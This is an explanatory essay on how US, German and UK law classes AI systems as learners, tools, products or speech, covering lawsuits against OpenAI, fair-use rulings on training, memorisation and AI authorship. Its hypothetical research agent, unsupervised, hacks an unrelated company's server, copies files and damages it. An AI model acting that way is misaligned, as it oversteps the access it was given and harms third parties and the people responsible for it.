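# How different fields of law treat AI systems, as learners or as tools

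## The legal categories an AI system can fall into

Legal systems mostly deal with artificial intelligence (AI) through categories that existed before it. In a copyright case, a court has to decide whether a company may copy books to build an AI model. A patent office has to decide whether an invention that came out of such a model has an inventor. In an injury case, a court may have to decide whether a chatbot is a defective product. The answers affect who owns a system's output and who pays when it does harm. The companies that build these systems describe them differently in different kinds of cases.

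Authors and news publishers are suing OpenAI in New York for using their work to train the language models that generate text for its chatbot, ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a brief against the publishers, says that a model "draws on what it has read" when it answers a question. A companion brief against the book authors (OpenAI, 2026) compares training to a student working through practice exams.

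OpenAI has described ChatGPT differently in a dispute over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, in which two people died. The widow of one of them sued in May 2026. *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) reports that she blames ChatGPT for advising the gunman and says OpenAI should have built it to alert someone who could call the police. OpenAI denies wrongdoing, and its spokesman called ChatGPT "a general-purpose tool used by hundreds of millions of people" (FOX 35 Orlando, *ChatGPT lawsuit*). The company has since asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

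The same technology is thus described as reading and studying in one courtroom and as someone's tool in another. OpenAI uses both descriptions itself. In its brief against the publishers, seven pages after the line about reading, it defends the copying as a way to "create a tool" that makes facts easier to find. In a blog post about the same dispute, OpenAI (2024) wrote that its models should take in the world's information "just as humans obtain a broad education", but the post opens with the company's goal of developing "AI tools". The two descriptions contradict each other only if "learner" and "tool" are rival answers to the same legal question.

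### Subjects, objects and narrower labels

Most legal systems treat every entity as either a legal subject, which can hold rights and duties, or a legal object, which people can only own, use or regulate. There is no status in between. In a 2015 case that campaigners brought on behalf of two chimpanzees, a New York judge wrote that the law sorts entities in a "simple, binary, 'all-or-nothing' fashion". *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) traces the division back to Roman law and the early common law, and finds that AI systems count as objects wherever the law has ruled on the matter.

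When an object causes harm, the law normally traces the harm back to a subject, according to Alexander and colleagues, such as the manufacturer of a car with bad brakes or the owner of a dog that bites. If the harm can't be traced to anyone, lawyers call it an act of God. Even lawsuits that name an object as the defendant follow this pattern. The casks in *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1828, had no rights or duties. Naming goods as the defendant lets a court decide who may have them when their owner is unknown or absent.

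Within the two halves lawyers use narrower labels, and most of them already have a familiar occupant.

| Label | Everyday example | Subject or object | Who usually answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | A hammer | Object | The person using it |
| Product | A new car | Object | The maker or seller, if a defect caused the harm |
| Service | A haircut | Neither: an activity that a subject performs | The provider, if careless |
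| Legal agent | A shop manager who orders stock for the owner | Subject | The agent, and often the principal (here, the owner) |
| Fictional legal person | A limited company | Subject | The company, out of its own assets |
| Natural person | A neighbour | Subject | That person |

A hammer is a tool to the carpenter and a product to the factory. The choice of word matters because "tool" directs attention to the user as the one who should pay for harm, and "product" directs it to the maker. The parties dispute this in a second case against OpenAI, brought by Matthew and Maria Raine, whose sixteen-year-old son Adam died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. Their *First Amended Complaint* rests first on strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, and adds negligence claims, which do. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame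 in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI answered that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", which it says had urged the teenager to seek help more than 100 times. The company listed "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" among the possible causes, in a passage that Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* quotes at more length. Both sides treat ChatGPT as an object and disagree about whether responsibility lies with its maker or with how it was used.

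A third description, protected speech, has since joined the other two. After a gunwoman killed eight people at Tumbler Ridge in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI faced more lawsuits. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reported the company's argument that conversations with AI deserve the same protection as books and video games under the First Amendment, the free-speech clause of the US constitution. Books and video games are also objects, so winning this argument would not change the system's legal status, but it would limit what a court could make OpenAI pay for the system's words.

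### What "learner" describes

"Learner" is not in the table because it is not a legal status. Children and dogs both learn, but the law treats children as subjects and dogs as objects. The word describes how something came to behave as it does, and a court needs a further reason to recognize any right or duty.

OpenAI argues that its own purpose in copying the books was new enough to count as fair use, the US defence that permits some unlicensed copying. This defence does not depend on giving the model a legal status, because the party claiming it is OpenAI, which as a company is already a legal subject. The claim that the model learns is evidence about what OpenAI was doing. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reported that all sides put their arguments to the judge in September. OpenAI's running record of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’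 lawsuit*, had entries up to 30 October 2026 and listed no ruling on fair use.

Training is easier to understand without the word "learning". OpenAI's brief against the authors outlines the process, and although an advocate wrote the brief, the outline matches the standard account.

The company first gathers between hundreds of billions and tens of trillions of words of text, largely from the internet. Software removes duplicates, turns words and parts of words into numbers, and cuts the result into excerpts. The company makes copies during this stage, before the model has learned anything, so a copyright owner can object to the copying no matter what the next stage is called.

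Pretraining comes next. The model is a very large formula containing up to trillions of adjustable numbers, known as parameters or weights, which start out random. The training software feeds in an excerpt such as "drink red wine with", and the formula gives a probability for each possible next word, such as 35% for "chicken" and 20% for "beef". The software measures the gap between these probabilities and the word that came next in the original text, then adjusts the weights so that the gap would have been slightly smaller. It repeats this millions of times on different excerpts. The weights gradually come to reflect grammar, common facts and much else that helps with prediction. Engineers check progress on text they held back from training, because a good score there shows that the model has picked up patterns that apply beyond its training examples.

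In the comparison with a student, practice papers stand for the training excerpts, the answer key for the real next word, and the final exam for the text held back. OpenAI calls the analogy rough, and at one point puts "learns" in quotation marks and explains that it means encoding patterns in numerical values. The analogy works well in that the student and the model both improve through feedback. It is weaker where the student "thinks about what she can learn" from her mistakes, because the corresponding step in training is an arithmetical adjustment.

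A pretrained model continues text. Developers train it further, partly by reward, so that it answers questions and carries out tasks. People or other programs score the model's attempts, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a system that writes computer code, the score might be whether the code passes a test.

Engineers who build a language model write the training procedure and choose the data and the rewards, but they do not set the individual weights by hand, and a given weight seldom has a meaning that anyone could look up. In ordinary tax software, by contrast, a programmer writes the rule for each box on the form, so if the total is wrong, somebody can find the faulty line. According to OpenAI's brief, pretraining offers no way to distinguish a common idiom from a much-quoted passage in a copyrighted novel, so a model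 may come to reproduce both. With no line of code to delete, the company removed repeated passages from the data, altered the training procedure, trained the models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and filtered the output. A developer in this position has less direct control than a tax software programmer, but still makes many decisions that a court can examine.

### Learning, unpredictability and acting alone

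Arguments about AI and law often conflate three properties of a system: its behaviour comes from data, people cannot predict what it will do, and it acts without anyone supervising each step. Any of these can occur without the others. A machine that reads handwritten postcodes may have learned from a million envelopes and still give the same answer every time it scans the same one. A lottery machine is unpredictable but has learned nothing. A thermostat follows one fixed rule and runs a heating system all winter without supervision.

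In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) distinguish unpredictable output from unpredictable action. A person using an image generator can't predict which picture a prompt will produce, but knows that it will produce a picture. The user writes the prompt, looks at the results and picks one. An AI agent plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision, and its steps are unpredictable as well as its results. If a user asks for a research report, the agent decides which sources to search, which to believe and how to arrange the findings, while the user decides the report's purpose and what to do with it. Mukherjee and Chang describe this as agency over the means but not the ends.

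The three properties matter to different legal questions. Learning from data raises the question of whether the developer could lawfully copy the data. Unpredictability affects what a careful developer or user should have foreseen, but the unpredictable behaviour may be a person's rather than the system's. In the Florida case, for example, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned. Acting without supervision makes it harder to legally attribute an act, statement or work to a particular person.

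Learning, unpredictability and autonomy do not turn a legal object into a legal subject, even in combination. A dog can learn, surprise its owner and run off on its own, but it is still property. Instead of changing the dog's status, the law has adapted its liability rules. Under the American rule that Mukherjee and Chang cite, someone who keeps a domestic animal that they know to be abnormally dangerous is strictly liable for the harm it does.

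Scholars disagree about how far such adaptation can go. Alexander and colleagues think today's copyright and liability cases may be manageable if AI is treated as an object, but they expect more humanlike systems to cause worse problems. Mukherjee and Chang think the problems already exist, because when a person works with an agent, the human and machine contributions are in practice impossible to separate. Their claim seems right for the structure of a long report but is less convincing for a purchase, which leaves a record of what the agent bought, when, and with whose money.

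### One agent at work

A hypothetical case raises all these questions. A developer copies a large collection of books, many still in copyright, trains a model on them, and sells access to the model as an AI agent. "Agent" is an engineering term here and does not make the system a legal agent, which is a person who acts for another. A customer who runs a small laboratory asks the system to look into enzymes that break down plastic and gives it a payment account for supplies.

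The agent drafts a report on existing research. It then proposes a new enzyme whose structure nobody at the laboratory had thought of, and orders chemicals from a supplier so the staff can test the idea. Finally, while looking for measurements that no public source contains, it finds a weakness in an unrelated company's server, breaks in, and copies files, damaging the system in the process. Neither the developer nor the customer told it to break in, and nobody was watching.

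Each step puts a different person in front of a court or an official. The authors want to know whether the developer could use their books without paying. The customer wants copyright in the report, which requires a human author, and a patent on the enzyme, which requires a human inventor. The supplier wants its invoice paid, so it needs the order to bind someone. The company with the broken server wants compensation, but the developer and the customer may both deny responsibility, which some scholars call a responsibility gap. The agent cannot pay for the repairs because it is legally an object and owns nothing, so the server's owner bears the cost unless another legal subject pays.

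## Copyright and the claim that training is learning

Copyright gives authors control over copying their work and over related acts, such as selling copies or adapting the work for film, but not over reading it. Someone who borrows a novel from a library, remembers how its plot works and writes another novel influenced by it owes the first author nothing, because that person never copied the book. A developer that trains a language model on the same novel copies it several times before training starts. When AI companies say that a model learns as a person does, they are arguing that this copying, like reading, should not require the author's permission.

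### The four factors

In the United States that argument belongs to the fair use defence. Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors for a judge to weigh:

- The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Lawyers call a use with a new purpose or character transformative, and it has a better chance of being fair.
- The nature of the copied work. Novels get more protection than factual writing, and unpublished work more than published.
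- The amount copied, compared with the whole work and with what the purpose reasonably required.
- The effect on the potential market for the work or on its value. Copies that replace sales of the original count against the person who made them.

No factor decides a case alone, and a use can be fair even though one of them points the other way.

A company can compare training to learning in its arguments about both purpose and market effect. On purpose, it can say that it copied books so that its model would learn how language works, not to republish them. On market effect, it can say that new writing produced with the model competes with the old books the way a well-read person's writing does, and that nobody has ever had to pay for that kind of competition.

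All four fair use factors concern the defendant's use of the work. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court told judges to look objectively at what the user did with the original work. In a training case, the user is the company, whatever the model may have learned.

### The case for the comparison

In "Fair Learning" (Texas Law Review, 2021), Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey argue that copying works to train a machine-learning system should normally be fair use when the developer needs only the parts that copyright doesn't protect. Copyright protects the way an author expresses something but leaves facts, ideas and methods free for everyone, and training often requires only these. A developer who trains a self-driving car on photographs of stop signs wants the car to recognize stop signs and has no interest in the photographer's lighting or framing, but can't get at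 the unprotected information without copying the whole photograph. Lemley and Casey add that a training set may contain works by millions of owners, so a duty to license every work would in effect rule out large training sets.

Lemley and Casey think the case for fair use is weaker if a developer copies songs to capture what is expressive in them, for example to produce convincing imitations of one singer's material.

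US courts had already accepted part of this reasoning for software. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade bought Sega's game cartridges and copied their code to find out what a game needed to run on Sega's console. The appeals court allowed the copying because it was necessary to reach functional requirements that copyright did not protect.

Google applied the same reasoning to generative AI in comments to the US Copyright Office in 2023. It argued that if a developer could train a model without making copies, there would be no copyright question, because training would then be like reading a book for its facts and ideas. In Google's view, the technical need to make copies should not change the answer. OpenAI makes the same argument in its New York briefs, with the comparison to a student.

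But the comparison also works against the companies, because people buy books to read and learn from them. If training were like reading, it would have the same purpose as the book, and fair use favours a different purpose. A student who photocopies a textbook also learns from it, but has still avoided buying one. In the first US ruling on whether training a generative model is fair use, it was the authors suing the company who compared training to reading.

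### What Judge Alsup compared and what he held

Judge William Alsup gave that ruling on 23 June 2025 in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (N.D. Cal., 2025), a case brought by three writers. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had set out to collect "all the books in the world". It first downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites. Later it bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Its engineers chose books from this library for training and copied each one many more times while preparing the text and training the model. The writers argued that the finished model held one more copy in compressed form, and Alsup assumed for his ruling that they were right.

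The authors argued that training a model on their books was like using the books to teach a person to read and write, so they should be able to forbid it. Alsup used the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. He wrote that readers may have to pay to get a book, but that making them pay again each time they reread it, recall it or draw on it in new writing "would be unthinkable". The authors then objected that Anthropic wanted its models to absorb the creative part of their books as well as the facts. Alsup replied that a person who memorises the modern classics and then writes in a blend of their styles does not infringe copyright. The authors also predicted a flood of competing books. Alsup assumed this would happen, but compared their complaint to one about "training schoolchildren to write well".

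Alsup's holding, that Anthropic's use of the books to train its models was fair, is narrower than these comparisons. In assessing the purpose of the use, he relied on the difference between a book and a system that answers prompts with new text. He stressed that the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing passage. Anthropic had placed filtering software between the model and the public, which he likened to Google's limits on how much of a scanned book its search users could see. If infringing text had reached users, he wrote, the authors would have a different case. This reasoning does not depend on a model resembling a reader. Alsup also called the training copies "as orthogonal as can be imagined to the ordinary use of a book", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training is a kind of reading.

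The comparison with schoolchildren matters more to the result, because Alsup assumed that competing books would appear and needed a reason to disregard them. His reason was that the Copyright Act exists to encourage original works, not to shield authors from competition. He gave a similar answer to the claim that training was costing authors licence fees. He accepted that a market for training licences might well develop, but held that the Act did not entitle authors to it.

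Alsup applied the fair use factors separately to Anthropic's training copies, its scans of purchased books and its library of pirated books.

| Factor | Training copies | Scans of purchased books | Pirated library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | For fair use | For | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount copied | For | For | Against |
| Market effect | For | Neutral | Against |
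| Result | Fair | Fair | Not fair |

The scans were fair use for a narrow reason unrelated to AI: Anthropic had paid for each printed book and replaced it with one searchable file, which it did not share outside the company.

Anthropic argued that the pirated copies were justified by their eventual purpose, "a highly transformative use". The comparison between training and human learning worked against the company here, since a person who wants to learn from a book still has to buy or borrow it. Anthropic's own lawyer had said at the hearing that nobody can claim a research purpose and then "take any textbook you want". Alsup doubted that a company could ever justify pirating a book that was on sale, even if it trained on the copy at once and then deleted it. He did not have to settle the point, because Anthropic had kept pirated books after deciding never to train on them. He found that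 it was running a general library and had not paid for the contents.

Alsup ordered a trial over the pirated library, but the parties settled in August 2025 for around $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book. *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*, a case summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says the settlement resolves only Anthropic's past liability for pirated works. Anthropic was therefore paying for how it had acquired the books. No appeals court reviewed Alsup's view of training. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Law360 that the ruling shows companies how to continue training "with some guardrails". In practice, the main guardrail is to acquire the books lawfully. For the developer in the earlier example, who copied books to build a research agent, the source of those books could matter more than any account of how the model learned from them.

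### Objections to the comparison

Another judge of the same court, Vince Chhabria, answered Alsup two days later in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books, which it had also taken from pirate libraries. Chhabria wrote that teaching children to write is "not remotely like" making a product with which one person can generate countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time. He thought so many new works could reduce sales of the original books even if none copied them, an effect he called market dilution. He thought this effect would often be enough to defeat fair use.

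Meta still won because the authors had offered almost no evidence of dilution. Chhabria made clear that his ruling covered only those thirteen people. He also found the training highly transformative, because people read the books for entertainment or education, whereas Meta had copied them to build an innovative tool that could draft, translate and write code. He noted that a model does not take in a book as a person does. For fair use, then, describing the model as a tool helped Meta at least as much as describing it as a learner.

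Alsup and Chhabria disagree about what counts as harm, and comparing AI training to teaching schoolchildren does not resolve the disagreement. If copyright gives no protection against books that copy nothing, the number of such books is irrelevant and Alsup is right. If the market factor covers any loss that the defendant's copying causes, the number matters, and a class of thirty pupils is a poor model for a system with millions of users. Section 107 refers to the effect of "the use" without saying that the effect must come through infringing copies, so the wording leaves room for Chhabria's reading. Human learning offers little precedent because a person who reads a book makes no copy, so courts have had no occasion to ask whether that person's later novels count as market harm.

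The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress and registers works, rejected the comparison between training and human learning in a pre-publication report on generative AI training in May 2025. It objected that fair use has never excused everything people do in order to learn. A student, for example, can't copy every book in the library and justify it as self-education. The Office also argued that human memory is imperfect and shaped by personality and experience, while a developer makes exact copies and ends up with a system that can produce work at a speed and scale no person could match. It still expected that training a model on a large and varied collection would often be transformative, which favours fair use. The report does not bind courts, but the Office advised judges to look at what the finished system is for, how the developer got the works and what controls the developer puts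 on outputs.

Jacqueline Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the Copyright Office, attacks the premise behind "Fair Learning" in her article "Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use". The car in Lemley and Casey's example needs the fact that a stop sign is red and has eight sides. Charlesworth argues that a language model has no such store of facts separate from words. Developers train it on sequences of words because they want it to produce good sequences of words, and copyright protects an author's choice and order of words. The evidence in *Bartz* partly supports her. Alsup accepted that Anthropic had valued books for their "good writing", and that it could have trained its models without them by spending more on staff writers, engineers and computing. But her argument leaves a gap, because nobody owns good writing in general. A model can pick up how to pace a scene from thousands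 of novels without keeping any one author's sentences.

In "Unfair Learning" (2025), David Atkinson argues that the reasons given for treating AI companies' copying as fair would also excuse copying by people. Those reasons are that the model learns from the copies, that the learning benefits society and that licensing is inconvenient. People also learn and create, and they too find paying inconvenient. If these reasons justified copying, people should be free to download any book or film they hope to learn from, and hardly anyone would need to buy one. Since almost no one accepts that conclusion, Atkinson argues, the reasons can't justify the companies' copying either.

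A person who learns from books must still get them lawfully, so learning alone does not excuse copying. This objection has less force against Alsup's ruling, which required Anthropic to get its books lawfully too. It has more force against *Kadrey*, in which Chhabria assessed Meta's downloads from pirate libraries largely by the training they led to. A person who downloaded the same novels to become a better writer could hardly expect the same treatment. Meta's best answer would be that a person uses a novel as intended, by reading it, while training extracts statistical patterns from it, but Meta would then have to give up the comparison with human learning.

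In 2026, general-purpose models produced many new mathematical proofs, including proofs of famous open problems. This makes one of Atkinson's supporting points out of date, because he discounts the promised benefits to science partly on the basis that such models had produced no new proofs. It also strengthens the companies' claim that training serves copyright's stated aim of promoting "the progress of science". The reductio still holds, though, because people also prove theorems after reading copyrighted books, and universities still pay for their textbooks.

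### Thomson Reuters v. ROSS

The first US appeals court to rule on AI training found against the AI company. On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, decided *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, a dispute between a legal publisher and an AI start-up. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the three judges.

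Thomson Reuters runs Westlaw, a database of court decisions. Its editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a decision, and link each one to the passage it summarises. ROSS wanted to build a search engine that answered plain-English questions with the most relevant passages from about ten million judicial opinions, which are free of copyright. To train it, ROSS hired a contractor to write some 25,000 memos, each containing a legal question and four to six passages labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant as answers. The memo-writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions, and the passages they marked "great" were most often the ones Westlaw's editors had linked to those headnotes.

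In its written brief, ROSS called its use of the headnotes "spectacularly transformative", three months after Alsup had used the same adverb about Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Urges 3rd Cir. to Reverse First AI Training Fair Use Ruling* (2025). At the hearing in June, ROSS's lawyer told the judges that the ruling under appeal "brings into question the core technology of the AI revolution", according to the Third Circuit's transcript (2026). Montgomery-Reeves was unpersuaded and called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

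In assessing the purpose of the use, the court focused on ROSS's product rather than the training. The headnotes help lawyers find relevant law on Westlaw, and ROSS used them to build a rival service that does the same. ROSS's customers never saw a headnote, but the judges regarded training as an "intermediate step", in a passage quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). They accepted only that this step "arguably" made the use slightly different, and concluded that the use was "minimally transformative" at best.

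*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) covers the other fair use factors. The headnotes were published and largely factual, which helped ROSS a little. ROSS also pointed out that it had taken less than a tenth of one percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the court treated each headnote as a complete work and found that ROSS had not needed any of them. ROSS could have written its questions from the free opinions, but it used the headnotes because that was faster. The court wrote, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." Market effect favoured Thomson Reuters because ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw. ROSS advertised against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

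The court's reasons do not depend on whether training resembles human learning. Montgomery-Reeves explains in a footnote that a machine-learning program improves by analysing examples, "effectively learning to recognize patterns", but that is background for readers who do not know the technology. The court had to decide whether ROSS's use of the headnotes was fair. A trainee lawyer could study Westlaw's headnotes for a year and then join a rival without infringing copyright. ROSS's program may have picked up something similar, but ROSS had copied the headnotes to train it, and the judges asked what ROSS was making with the copies.

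How far the ruling reaches beyond search engines is disputed. The court noted that ROSS's AI "was not a generative AI" and returned only existing passages. Alsup had already drawn this distinction in *Bartz* when he discussed the trial court's decision against ROSS. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that copyright lawyers nevertheless expected other parties to test the reasoning in pending AI cases almost immediately. Madigan (2026), writing for a copyright owners' group, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the court's reasoning could hurt those defendants. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the decision as a disservice to fair use.

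Generative AI companies have an obvious answer to the point about purpose, since a chatbot that drafts emails and debugs code is no substitute for a particular novel. They may have more trouble with the remark about ease. Anthropic could have trained on other material at greater cost, but Alsup excused its choice because "reasonably necessary" does not mean strictly necessary and training a model takes billions of words. A judge who followed the Third Circuit might ask why the company had to use these authors' words. News publishers are also better placed than novelists to argue substitution, because a chatbot that answers questions about current events does part of a newspaper's job.

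### Whether a model contains copies

All these rulings concern copies that engineers made while building a model. The finished model may also contain copies, because some models can reproduce parts of their training material, which researchers call memorisation. If a model's weights contain a copy of a song, then everyone who stores or distributes the model may be copying the song, long after training has ended.

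Judge Alsup did not have to decide whether a model contains copies of the books it was trained on. He assumed that Anthropic's models had memorised the authors' books, quoting an exhibit that described the extent as "A LOT, like A LOT", and held that any copies inside the model shared the transformative purpose of training as long as they stayed inside it. The US Copyright Office thought that a model's weights may be copies where the model can produce protected text from its training data. Courts in Munich and London had to decide the question under laws with no general fair use defence, and reached opposite results within a week of each other in November 2025.

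GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, brought the Munich case against OpenAI. Users could get ChatGPT to reproduce most of the lyrics of nine well-known German songs with simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts and that their parameters only reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole. The Munich Regional Court found that the lyrics were too long and complex to have been reproduced by chance, so they must have been fixed in the model's weights. It held that it made no difference that they were there as probabilities instead of legible text. German law allows copying for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis that extracts information from works. The court held that this exception covers the copies a developer makes to prepare such analysis, but not keeping the works themselves in the model. The judgment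 was open to appeal when issued.

The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about the training itself because it could not show that any of it had taken place in the United Kingdom. It still argued that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could in principle be an infringing copy. But she found that this model was not one because it had never stored Getty's photographs, even though Stability had exposed it to copies of them during training. She gave Getty permission to appeal on this point in December 2025.

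The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. In GEMA's case, the model reproduced nine sets of lyrics almost word for word, whereas Getty did not argue that Stable Diffusion's weights held its photographs. Memorisation also varies from work to work within a single model. A song that appears on thousands of websites is far more likely to end up in the weights than a photograph the training software processed once, so it makes little sense to say that models in general do or do not contain copies. Calling training "learning" does not settle whether a model contains a copy, because a person who has learned a song by heart has also kept it. Copyright law does not treat that person's memory as a copy, but a file of weights is a physical record that a company can duplicate and sell.

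OpenAI also argued in Munich that even if ChatGPT had output the lyrics, the user who typed the prompt had produced them and should answer for them. This argument treated the system as the user's tool, although OpenAI had described it as a learner when the judges asked what was in it. The court held OpenAI responsible for both the model's contents and its output. OpenAI had chosen the training data, trained the models and run the service, while the users had only asked for songs by name.

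## Why an AI system cannot be an author or an inventor

OpenAI argued in Munich that a user who types a prompt produces the lyrics that come back. Users would have more reason to welcome that argument if the output were a valuable picture or a new enzyme, because copyright and patent rights both begin with the creator. In the United States, the author is the first owner of a copyright, and the inventor is the first owner of the right to a patent. A company that claims either right has to trace its claim to a human creator, and without one, there may be no copyright or patent to own.

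The computer scientist Stephen Thaler has spent years asking patent and copyright offices and courts to accept a machine as an author or inventor. He has lost almost everywhere, though he might have done better in some places if he had called the machine his tool.

### Thaler's picture

In 2019 Thaler applied to register copyright in *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture generated by a program he calls the Creativity Machine. He named the machine as the author and himself as the owner, and wrote that the machine had made the picture autonomously. The US Copyright Office refused because no human had created the picture. A three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025).

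The Copyright Act does not define "author", so Judge Patricia Millett worked out its meaning from the rest of the Act. An author owns the copyright as soon as the work exists, and a machine cannot own property. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some of the author's rights pass to a widow, widower or children. An owner transfers copyright with a signature. For unpublished works, the Act protects authors whatever their nationality or domicile, and joint authors must intend to merge their contributions. Machines have no lifespans, families, signatures, nationalities or intentions of this kind. Millett concluded that "machines are tools, not authors" because wherever the Act mentions machines, it treats them as things that people own, use and repair.

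Millett argued that these provisions make sense together if authors are human, and that several become absurd if they are not. She did not treat any one of them as essential. Married women in the nineteenth century wrote books that copyright protected, although the law barred them from owning the copyright. The point about property would also be close to circular on its own, since the only reason a machine cannot own anything is that the law classes it as an object.

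Millett also relied on the findings of a commission that Congress set up in 1974 to study computers and copyright. The commission concluded that a computer, "like a camera or a typewriter, is an inert instrument" that does only what people direct it to do. Millett used this conclusion as evidence of what "author" meant when Congress passed the Act in 1976, so her reading is not undermined by how poorly it describes an AI agent in 2026. If machines one day respond to economic incentives as people do, she wrote, Congress and the Copyright Office can deal with them then.

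Thaler argued that the law already accepts companies as authors, because the Act says that an employer is "considered the author" of what an employee writes as part of the job. Millett answered that the word "considered" passes a human author's rights to the employer and does not make the employer a creator. A company is a legal person and still cannot be an author unless a human first creates the work, so making an AI system a fictional legal person would not make it an author either.

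Thaler also argued that he was the author himself because he had built and used the machine. The judges did not rule on this argument because he raised it too late, after telling the Copyright Office more than once that the picture lacked "traditional human authorship".

In May 2025 the full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the case, and no judge asked for a vote. Thaler, in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, then asked the Supreme Court whether copyright can cover AI output made without a "direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person". The Solicitor General, who represents the government before the Court, advised against taking the case, according to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026). The Court denied the petition without comment on 2 March 2026, according to Bomboy (2026) in *Supreme Court denies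 artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. Schneider (2026), in *The Final Word?*, says this ends Thaler's effort "at least for now", but the denial is not a ruling on the question, so another appeals court could still disagree with the D.C. Circuit.

Alexander and colleagues say that some judges already struggle with systems that act on their own, and they list copyright as one of the areas where this happens. The judges in Thaler's case had little trouble, because he had conceded the only point that could have made it hard, which was whether he had contributed to the work himself. Wolters Kluwer's commentary on the ruling, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, welcomes the human-author rule but expects it to have little practical effect. That seems right, because few applicants will say that they contributed nothing.

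### How much control makes an author

A person who uses AI to assist their own creativity keeps full copyright protection, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the part of its AI study that deals with outputs. Material that the system generates is protected only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements", according to the Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025).

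The test follows from the rule that copyright protects expression, not ideas. Someone who tells a painter to paint a storm at sea has supplied an idea, and the painter's choices of colour, line and composition are the expression. The Office thinks that prompts are like this instruction. In a passage that the law firm Finnegan quotes, it wrote that a user "lacks control over the conversion of their ideas into fixed expression".

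The US Copyright Office gave an image generator a detailed prompt for a picture of a cat in a robe reading a newspaper. The picture matched the prompt, but the software determined the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression, and added a human hand that the prompt did not request. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* lists these additions. A user who dislikes the hand can revise the prompt, perhaps hundreds of times. In a passage that the National Law Review reproduces, the Office called this "re-rolling" the dice, because the user gets more pictures to choose from but no more control over how the system makes each one. The hours spent do not help the user claim authorship, because US copyright does not reward effort alone.

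Some artists also give up control, and commenters on the study cited Jackson Pollock, who dripped and flung paint at his canvases. The Office replied that Pollock still chose the colours, the number of layers and where each addition went, and carried out those choices with his own body. This reply works for Pollock but less well for a photographer who holds up a camera in a crowd and keeps the one good frame. Copyright protects that photograph even though the photographer decided very little of what is in it.

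The Office also limited its conclusion on prompts to "current generally available technology", which in January 2025 mostly meant systems that redrew the whole picture each time. It accepted that software could give users enough control if it let them select one region and change only that. A person can also own part of a mixed work. If an artist uploads a drawing and it remains visible in the output, copyright covers the drawing. In 2023 the Office registered the text of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and the arrangement of its pages, but excluded the images its author had generated with Midjourney.

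A court in Colorado is considering whether the Copyright Office has set the right limit on protection for works made with AI. Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He says he used more than 600 prompts, according to Mayer Brown's *Human input necessary for copyrightability of works created with artificial intelligence*. He then altered the picture in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. In August 2025 he asked the judge to rule in his favour without a trial, and compared his use of AI to a photographer's use of a camera.

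The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) asks the judge to uphold the refusal. The Office accepts that Allen's own changes were creative and says it would have registered them if he had disclaimed the underlying Midjourney image, but he declined and claimed the whole picture. The Office denies that it penalises artists for using AI and says it has registered thousands of works made with it, up from the hundreds it reported a year earlier. Law360's case record, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, listed no decision as of June 2026.

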